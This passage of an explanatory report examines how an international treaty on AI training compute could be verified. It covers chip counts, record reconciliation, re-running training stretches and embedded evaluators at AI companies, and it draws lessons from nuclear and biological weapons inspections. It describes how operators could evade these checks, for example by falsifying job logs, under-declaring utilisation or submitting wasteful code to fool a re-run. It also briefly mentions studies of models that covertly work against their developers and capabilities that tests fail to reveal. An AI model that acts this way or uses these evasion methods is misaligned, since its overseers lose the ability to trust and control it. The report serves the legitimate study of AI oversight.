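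The layers that rely on people could start soonest, though they may fail if everyone involved is loyal or lies well. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Security features inside chips could give inspectors the most precise information, but a state may not trust a foreign supplier's chips, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. But some taps and sensors could go onto existing hardware.

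Baker and colleagues intended these methods for runs that use thousands of AI chips for several months. MIRI's agreement would also have inspectors check runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which 16 of Northlake's chips could finish in about 18 days. Many of the runs on the inspectors' list would therefore be far smaller than the ones the methods were designed for.

| Check | Input | What inspectors do | What a match shows | Readiness in late 2026 |
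|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Register, serial numbers, factory and sales records | Count a random sample and compare serial numbers | The declared chips are on the site | Usable now |
| Data-centre visit | Access to server halls, cabling and power equipment | Compare the site with its description and install meters | The site could have done the declared work | Visits usable now, tamper-proof meters still in development |
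| Usage records | Job logs, power and network data | Compare totals from separate records | Declared jobs account for the site's computing | Logs exist, but an operator can falsify them |
| Partial re-run | Saved copies of the model, code and data | Repeat chosen stretches of training | The declared training produced the declared model | Research stage |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal documents, models and staff | Compare the company's claims with internal evidence | The claims agree with what the evaluators could see | Voluntary trials since October 2026 |

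### Counting chips and visiting sites

Northlake's first site has 100,000 chips, which would fill 12,500 servers at eight chips each. Inspectors could open a random sample rather than every server. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing or holds fake chips, a random sample of *n* servers has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> of including at least one of them. If *f* is one per cent, a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance.

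One per cent of this site's chips is 1,000, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month if moved to another site. Inspectors who wanted the same confidence of noticing 100 missing chips would, by the formula, have to sample nearly 3,000 servers, which is tedious but feasible. They would also need the manufacturer's records, or they would only be comparing Northlake's chips with Northlake's own list.

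A visit adds information about cabling and power supply, which limit what the chips can do together, but it is much less useful for reading records. After the Hugging Face break-in, two staff members of METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and a researcher from another organisation investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI had invited these investigators, whereas treaty inspectors might have to get through as many records at a site whose owner hoped they would miss something.

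### Reconciling one cluster's records

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. It runs for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that useful work takes up 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed. The total is

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Inspectors add up the declared jobs and find that they make up only 90 per cent of the total, which leaves about 10<sup>24</sup> operations unaccounted for.

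| Threshold | Operations | Size of the gap relative to the threshold | Time the whole cluster would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Danger Threshold | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,000 times | 4 minutes |
| MIRI, Monitored Threshold | 10<sup>22</sup> | 100 times | 42 minutes |
| MIRI, limit on post-training | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 times | 7 hours |
| MIRI, Strict Threshold, and Miotti, Moratorium Threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> | About equal | 2.9 days |
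| PauseAI | 10<sup>25</sup> | A tenth | 29 days |
| Forethought | 10<sup>27</sup> | A thousandth | 8 years |

A complete illegal run could fit inside the gap under MIRI's agreement or Miotti's draft, but the gap would hardly matter under Forethought's treaty. To notice a missing run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations at this cluster, inspectors need records that agree to within about 10 per cent. For a run of 10<sup>22</sup>, they need agreement to within 0.1 per cent.

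Honest operators could easily have a gap of 10 per cent. Three days of breakdowns and failed jobs in a month would produce one. So would utilisation of 36 per cent instead of 40, and engineers often can't predict utilisation that closely. A dishonest operator could exploit this by achieving 44 per cent, declaring 40 and using the difference for another model.

Power meters would help, but Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to predict how efficiently a given cluster should run a given job and how much power it should draw. Some programs, such as FlashAttention, also repeat calculations on purpose, so the chips may perform more operations than the training strictly needs. Inspectors and operators would have to agree on whether to count the repeats.

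In any case, a treaty should state the tolerated gap in operations rather than as a percentage. Ten per cent of Northlake's 90-day run is 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough for 31 runs at MIRI's ceiling. The treaty should also carry the gap forward from month to month. Otherwise the operator of the smaller cluster could leave one per cent unexplained every month and accumulate 10<sup>24</sup> operations in ten months without failing a monthly check.

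### Re-running part of the training

When records are in doubt, inspectors could repeat some of the training. Shavit's scheme uses a variant of proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues described in 2021. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, together with the code, the settings and the order of the training data. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the declared steps from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one. If they differ by more than rounding errors can explain, the record is false or incomplete.

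Suppose Northlake divides its run of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations into 1,000 equal stretches and has invented the records for 5 per cent of them. Re-running ten randomly chosen stretches gives inspectors a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. They would need to re-run 45 for a 90 per cent chance. Re-running ten takes 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and would occupy 1,000 of Northlake's chips for 90 days. The inspectors would have to use computers that both they and the inspected state trusted, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks that remain.

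A match can also be misleading. Northlake could declare a wasteful program that performs every calculation twice, run an efficient version in half the time, and use the other half to train something else. The re-run would still reproduce the declared model perfectly. Baker and colleagues list, among the open research problems, tests that detect code and data designed to fool a re-run. Until such tests exist, an expert has to read the code and judge whether a competent team would have written it that way.

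Training runs also change along the way, for example when engineers alter a setting after a fault, and unreported changes could make an honest developer's run fail the check. Under MIRI's agreement, the receiving body would approve a set of small modifications beforehand, and the developer would report each one when making it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A meter can't check a statement about what an unreleased model can do, or how many people are working on cheaper training. Someone has to read internal documents and talk to staff, which embedded evaluators (outside experts working inside a company) could do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded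 Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific claims, which is close to what an inspector does with a declaration.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

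Anthropic has since gone further by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

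Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A treaty body could hardly accept an inspector with that much business at stake.

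OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will share its findings primarily with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

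The fourth group, the non-profit Transluce, was to start a six-week pilot in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. These models matter most for a reporting treaty, since other governments can test released models themselves.

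Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she thinks only two of the four are allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. The terms support his conclusion, since OpenAI's pilots are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with one evaluator, which largely fulfils Anthropic's promise.

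Formal access also helps little if employees are afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Staff who have heard only the two men's account may still say nothing to an inspector.

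A METR study that Anthropic agreed to before the September pledge gives the clearest evidence of what inside access can add. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI's help with the research. Chip counts and electricity records alone would therefore not have shown it.

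METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, which an outsider with only the public report could not have done. This comes very close to testing whether a declaration is correct. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

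Claims about a model's abilities will remain harder to confirm than claims about chips, even with full access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A developer might therefore sincerely declare that a model cannot do AI research, and every test might support the declaration, even though the model can do it.

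### The risks of telling an inspector

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company can't publish. Those are among the first things a reporting treaty would require. Governments have similar worries about military work. A register of every data centre's location and capacity would help an enemy choose targets.

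Concern that disclosing a method could speed up dangerous research has already limited one public assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. Anthropic gains commercially from this secrecy, but the argument is sound, and it would apply equally to a report that a hundred governments could read.

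All these dangers grow if one organisation keeps everything. The receiving body MIRI proposes would hold the location of every sizeable cluster and perhaps copies of models. A thief who broke into its archive could get what would otherwise take break-ins at dozens of laboratories. Much smaller organisations already attract attackers. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which intruders stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A treaty archive would interest the world's best intelligence services, including those of some states that had joined the treaty.

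The receiving body should therefore store as little as it can. It needs locations, chip counts, compute totals and inspection results. Code, data and model weights can stay with the developer, as long as inspectors can examine them there and detect any later changes.

### Ways to limit what inspectors see

Tiered access lets different people see different amounts of information. Anthropic is developing three levels, and a treaty could set its own. For example, a few inspectors with security clearance would read Northlake's code, the receiving body's analysts would see compute totals, and other governments would learn only whether the site had passed. Those governments would have to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence, as readers of METR's redacted report must. The United States and China would probably insist on the evidence, as MIRI's drafters expect. Even the top level can have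 gaps. METR may not see model architecture at Anthropic, yet the transformer, a new architecture, brought one of the largest savings in compute so far.

Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive site under restrictions that they negotiate with the host. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an inspected state to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples, but logging off the computers at a data centre would remove most of the evidence. The host would have to show records on its own screens, and could choose what to leave out.

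OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research show how much a company can hide through an escort system. OpenAI selects which employees the evaluators may approach, and Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Treaty inspectors should have at least that right. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

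Sealed records stay with the developer in encrypted form until someone has grounds for suspicion. The receiving body keeps only a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each record. This short string of characters would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Northlake could seal its training logs every night, and inspectors could later prove that it hadn't rewritten them. A thief who stole the fingerprints would learn almost nothing about the contents.

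But a fingerprint can't show that the log was true when Northlake sealed it. Inspectors can't see the record's contents until it is opened, so any grounds for suspicion must come from other evidence. Opening a few records at random each month would reduce this weakness but sacrifice some secrecy. A developer could also block inspection by losing the key, or claiming to, so the treaty could require it to leave a copy with a third party or split one among several.

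Cryptographic proofs could conceal the most information. A zero-knowledge proof convinces an inspector that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information. Northlake might prove that a program and data with specific fingerprints produced its model in fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Producing such a proof currently takes far more computing than the training itself, so nobody can use this method for a large run. A secure chip that signs a statement of what it has run needs less computing, but the inspector has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

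With either technique, the inspector gets an answer only to the question in the treaty. Someone reading Northlake's code might notice a new training method that the negotiators had not thought to ask about, but a valid proof that the run stayed below the limit would not reveal it.

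## What weapons inspections show about incomplete declarations

Nuclear inspections in Iraq in the 1980s were also accurate but too narrow. The IAEA mostly checked whether the nuclear material a state had declared was still in place. Its inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to count the reactor fuel, and in November 1990 all of it was there. By then thousands of Iraqis were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings on the same site. Iraq was also preparing to use the declared fuel in a weapon before the inspectors returned.

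The agency's standard agreement gives it the right to ask for a special inspection if it considers its information inadequate (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). But it needed a reason to ask, and it had never used this right to search for an undeclared site.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq's first declarations still left out its uranium enrichment programme. An Iraqi defector described large electromagnets for separating uranium isotopes, and American satellite images helped inspectors track the equipment as Iraq moved it. In June they photographed trucks driving off with it while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July, and in September inspectors found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad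 office building. Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency had lacked both this intelligence and this level of access.

### How samples exposed North Korea's declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 10 April 1992, and the country submitted its first report on its nuclear material on 4 May. The report looked surprisingly open. American satellites had already spotted a building that seemed to be a plant for separating plutonium, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) cited a delegation as saying the building was missing from a list recently given to the agency. The 4 May report did include it, as a "radiochemical laboratory".

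North Korea said that it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the leftover waste, according to the IAEA. Such samples can be dated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the build-up starts again from zero. After *t* years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

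2<sup>*t*/14.3</sup> − 1,

or about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium from a single campaign should all have the same age, but the agency found signs of separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste also failed to match each other. As IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* puts it, the analysis suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

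The samples could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the agency wanted samples from two places that seemed to hold more waste. North Korea had covered one of them with earth and landscaped it that autumn. According to the IAEA, North Korean officials replied at a meeting in Vienna, which ended on 1 December 1992, that it would not be "normal" to take samples during such a visit. In February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, using American satellite images to support its case. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

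Inspectors lost another chance to check the declaration in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor. By measuring selected rods whose original positions in the core were known, they could have worked out whether the fuel was the first load or a replacement for fuel already used to make plutonium. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, warned that the way North Korea was removing the rods would make it impossible to verify how much plutonium it had produced, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The IAEA (2002) was still unable to verify the 1992 declaration. Its inspectors have had no access to the country since April 2009, according to a 2022 agency report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace. A few samples were enough to discredit the declaration within months, but nobody outside North Korea has been able to establish what a complete one would have contained.

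### The duty to declare nuclear research

Iraq prompted a review of the whole inspection system, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an extra agreement that states could add to their existing ones. An IAEA brochure describes its main aim as assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". Article 2 of IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) therefore makes states declare much more than nuclear material, including a description of every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, the manufacture of 15 kinds of equipment or structure, and exports of specified equipment. VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains that the manufacturing list covers key chokepoints. For example, a state that wants to enrich uranium with centrifuges needs someone to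 make rotor tubes.

The closest precedent for declaring AI research is Article 2.a.(i) of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, which covers research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, such as testing a new centrifuge before anyone has put uranium in it. Earlier agreements applied to nuclear material, so a laboratory doing this work had nothing to report.

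| Research without nuclear material | Duty on the state | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle work that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf | Must declare | General description and location |
| Private work on enrichment, reprocessing or certain radioactive wastes | Must make "every reasonable effort" | General description and location |
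| Other private fuel-cycle work, such as reactor design | None | – |
| Planned fuel-cycle work that the authorities have approved | Must declare | General plans for the next ten years |
| Theoretical or basic research, and medical or agricultural uses | None | – |

The declaration briefly describes the subject and place of the work, but not its results. A state must declare its own research "anywhere", so moving a project to a laboratory abroad would not exempt it. The state has 180 days to make its first declaration and must update it by 15 May each year, even if only to report that nothing has changed. The agency can ask the state to expand on or clarify anything in the declaration.

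Article 18 defines the research by subject. It must be "specifically related" to developing a process or system in one of seven areas, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. This makes the duty reasonably clear to a scientist, but none of the seven areas is weapon design. The clause would not require a state to report a physicist's research on how conventional explosives could compress a uranium core, even though such research would be highly alarming.

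The division between public and private research was a compromise. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the first draft covered all such research "to the extent known" to the state. Germany objected that many companies and scientific bodies planned and paid for their own work, most of it without any licence or registration. Japan added that governments could not usually get this information from companies or guarantee that it was correct. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop the research duty. The United States and most other speakers opposed weakening the duty on private research, but the chairman's next draft weakened it, and nobody objected at the following meetings.

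Mexico warned that "every reasonable effort" was too vague and might create loopholes, while the chairman insisted that it meant a very serious effort. Belgium and Germany had wanted to make the reporting duties subject to national law. The agency's staff correctly replied that a state could then pass laws to neutralise the protocol, and the final text leaves that qualification out.

Inspectors can check research declarations, but Article 4 of the protocol forbids the agency to verify them "mechanistically or systematically". The agency may visit a declared research laboratory away from a nuclear site only to resolve a question or inconsistency. It normally gives 24 hours' written notice, and the state usually gets a chance to explain first. At the laboratory, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records.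 If the state cannot give access, it must try to satisfy the agency by other means. The agency may also ask to take environmental samples at places that no declaration mentions, and the state must likewise try other means if it cannot admit the inspectors.

Because the agency visits only selected sites, the declarations are useful mainly for comparison with other information. If scientists publish a paper on laser enrichment from an institute that their government has not listed, the agency can ask the government about that specific institute.

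South Korea shows how well this can work. Its protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, while making its first declaration, the government disclosed that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. It said it had not known about the work. The agency had already shown an interest in the institute's laser research and was likely to ask more once that research was listed. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but without the new duty to declare such research, the government might never have asked its own scientists about it.

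The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept much weaker versions. The UK government declares fuel-cycle research only if it is done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one. The American protocol lets the government exclude activities on national security grounds. The research clause has therefore never been tested on the secret programmes of these five states, which have the most to hide.

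### How the IAEA reaches its "broader conclusion"

The agency's strongest finding about a state, which analysts call the broader conclusion, is that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities during the year. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency can make the second finding only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.

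Analysts at the agency look for inconsistencies across everything they have on the state as a whole: its declarations, inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. If a state imports special steel that its declared plants have no use for, the analysts can ask about it and perhaps visit. They repeat the evaluation every year.

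Reaching this conclusion can take a long time. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running in the agency's report for 2025, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. The first was for 2022, about twelve years after the country's protocol came into force in December 2010, even though the country was cooperating. Once a state has the conclusion, the agency can reduce some routine inspections.

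The latest figures come from the agency's Safeguards Statement for 2025, as summarised by the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News. Of 190 states under safeguards, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of those also had additional protocols in force. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. The year before, it had reached the broader conclusion for 75 of 137 states, including Morocco for the first time.

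Even with nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks in a year, the agency concludes that declarations are complete in only about 54 per cent of the states that have accepted its extra powers. The low share is partly to its credit, because the agency would be less believable if it certified every cooperative government. But it still bases its conclusions on finding no sign of hidden work, so it could miss a small laboratory that leaves no detectable signs.

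### Iran and the limits of partial access

Samples also exposed gaps in Iran's declarations. Inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Their leads included documents Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It assesses that all three sites belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency's director general said that Iran had tried to sanitise the sites where inspectors found the particles. Iran denies ever having sought nuclear weapons.

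Cleaning a site therefore did not remove all the evidence. The remaining particles could still embarrass a government more than fifteen years later, but they could not show where all the material had gone. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council after Iran failed to explain the traces, as UNN's *For the first time in 20 years, the IAEA has referred* (2026) reported.

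In Iran, inspectors can no longer confirm even what the state did declare. They have had no access to its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before.

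Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not continue while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. This argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it has some merit, because a state that expects its enemies to bomb whatever it declares has a reason to keep quiet about lawful plants as well as illegal ones.

### The Soviet programme and the annual biological reports

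The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries (the governments that keep the official treaty documents), was already building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and also made vaccines and medicines. Fermenters for growing a vaccine strain can also grow a weapons agent, so a picture of a Biopreparat building proved little.

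In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. In the early 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

Defectors gave the clearest account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a far larger effort than Western intelligence services had believed possible. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that vaccine research could not easily explain, though their hosts denied that the programme existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek,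 formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States and described it in detail.

The Soviet Union had meanwhile been taking part in the convention's annual confidence-building reports, which the parties agreed on in 1986 and revised in 1991 and 2011. In these reports, governments describe their high-security laboratories, biological defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine plants. The form on defence research is another precedent for declaring research, since it covers aims, funding and facilities. Form F covers past offensive and defensive programmes, according to the United Nations' *How to submit*, but the parties added it only in 1991. Russia used it in 1992 to acknowledge the Soviet offensive programme, but Britain and the United States considered its account incomplete.

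Participation has improved. States had submitted 106 reports for 2023, 113 for 2024 and 101 for 2025 by the time CBW Events (2025), a publication that follows these meetings, counted them. The convention has almost 190 parties, so about 60 per cent reported in 2024. Many reports remain closed to the public because the United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions* gives open access only to those whose governments have consented.

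Nobody is responsible for checking whether governments' reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are true. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation and a shortage of analysis. Regular reporting doesn't prove that a government is open, because it may have learned what an innocent report looks like. The reports would be more useful if someone compared each year's with the last and with published research. The parties set up a working group in 2022, which has been discussing transparency, compliance and verification and was still meeting in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

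### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

In Iraq after 1991, by contrast, a UN commission could inspect anything and compare each declaration with the one before. The Security Council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of all Iraq's banned weapons programmes. Iraq submitted several documents under that title and repeatedly had to replace them when new evidence emerged.

Iraq said at first that it had no biological weapons programme, only some research for defence. UN inspectors then traced its purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes. Iraq said the medium was for its hospitals, but they needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so it had bought almost two centuries' supply. Inspectors could account for only about 22 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had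 produced biological agents for military use, but it denied having put them into weapons.

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to boxes on a chicken farm containing more than half a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden. The documents revealed a 1990 plan to use declared reactor fuel in a nuclear bomb. Iraq submitted another biological disclosure in 1997, which outside experts again judged incomplete.

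Purchase records were particularly useful because foreign companies held copies that Iraq couldn't alter. But getting this far took four years of unusually strong inspection powers and a well-placed defector, in a country that had just lost a war. Each correction also made the next declaration harder to believe, even where it was true.

### Disbelieving a state whose weapons were gone

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991. It kept poor records and had no inspectors present, apparently to conceal how much it had once had. When it later claimed to have nothing left, it could not prove it. Inspectors could dig up bomb fragments and test the soil where Iraq said it had poured away anthrax, but these methods gave only rough estimates of the quantities destroyed.

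In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to make an accurate, full and complete declaration. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages in December and said it had no weapons of mass destruction. Much of the text came from earlier disclosures and did not settle the old discrepancies. Blix, who by then headed the UN's new inspection body for Iraq, told the Council that unaccounted-for weapons might not exist. His inspectors made 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003, and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its programmes. The IAEA also reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and found that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forged.

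The United States and Britain invaded anyway. An American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not rebuilt it, and that its nuclear programme had ended the same year. Soldiers did find chemical shells from before 1991, many of them badly corroded, so the 2002 declaration wasn't strictly complete, but it was right on the question that led to war.

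Gaps in records can easily lead inspectors to suspect a state that is hiding nothing. Suppose that inspectors find unexplained gaps in the records of 90 per cent of states that are hiding weapons and 20 per cent of those that are not. If 5 states in 100 are hiding weapons, inspectors will find gaps in about 4.5 guilty states and 19 innocent ones, so fewer than one in five of the suspected states would be guilty. For a state with Iraq's history, a starting estimate of 50 per cent might be fairer, and a gap would then raise the probability of guilt to about 82 per cent. Suspicion of Iraq was therefore reasonable in 2002, but nearly one in five such suspicions would be wrong.

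Evidence from new inspections should then have counted for more than it did. Inspectors searched places that intelligence services had recommended and found no banned stockpiles. If the services had known where the weapons were, those visits should have been the most likely to find them.

Defectors also proved much less reliable than in 1991 or 1995. An Iraqi informant whom intelligence officers called Curveball invented an account of mobile biological laboratories, which US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the Security Council in February 2003. Kamel had told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but governments gave far more attention to what he revealed about their production. A defector can describe a hidden programme that could not be identified from satellite images, but may also lie for money or asylum. Inspectors therefore need independent evidence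 to check the account, such as a sample or a supplier's invoice.

Iraq contributed to the mistake by obstructing inspectors for years. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to stay unsure whether he still had weapons. A government can have reasons to appear to be hiding weapons it does not have, so inspectors cannot safely treat poor cooperation as proof of a violation.

### Governments that opened their files

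South Africa gave inspectors far better evidence. It had built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material that October but did not mention the bombs, which no longer existed. President F. W. de Klerk announced them in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine the programme's whole history.

The agency had already begun to check whether the material declaration was complete, using the operating records of the enrichment plant. The uranium-235 that enters such a plant must leave it either in the enriched product or in the depleted waste. If *F* is the mass of uranium fed in, and *x*<sub>F</sub>, *x*<sub>P</sub> and *x*<sub>W</sub> are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, then the mass of product is

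*P* = *F* (*x*<sub>F</sub> − *x*<sub>W</sub>) / (*x*<sub>P</sub> − *x*<sub>W</sub>).

A hypothetical plant uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, to make a product containing 90 per cent. The plant made about 347 kilograms of product if its waste contains 0.40 per cent uranium-235, but about 325 kilograms if the waste contains 0.42 per cent. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring the waste therefore changes the production estimate by 22 kilograms, which contain about 20 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb.

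South Africa's figures for enriched uranium did not balance at first. Its officials supplied years of daily operating records and let inspectors interview former staff and visit any site they asked to see. Inspectors remeasured material, examined the remains of the bomb programme and watched workers fill in two shafts that South Africa had drilled in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests. By late 1993 the agency considered the amount of enriched uranium consistent with what the plant could have made, and it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

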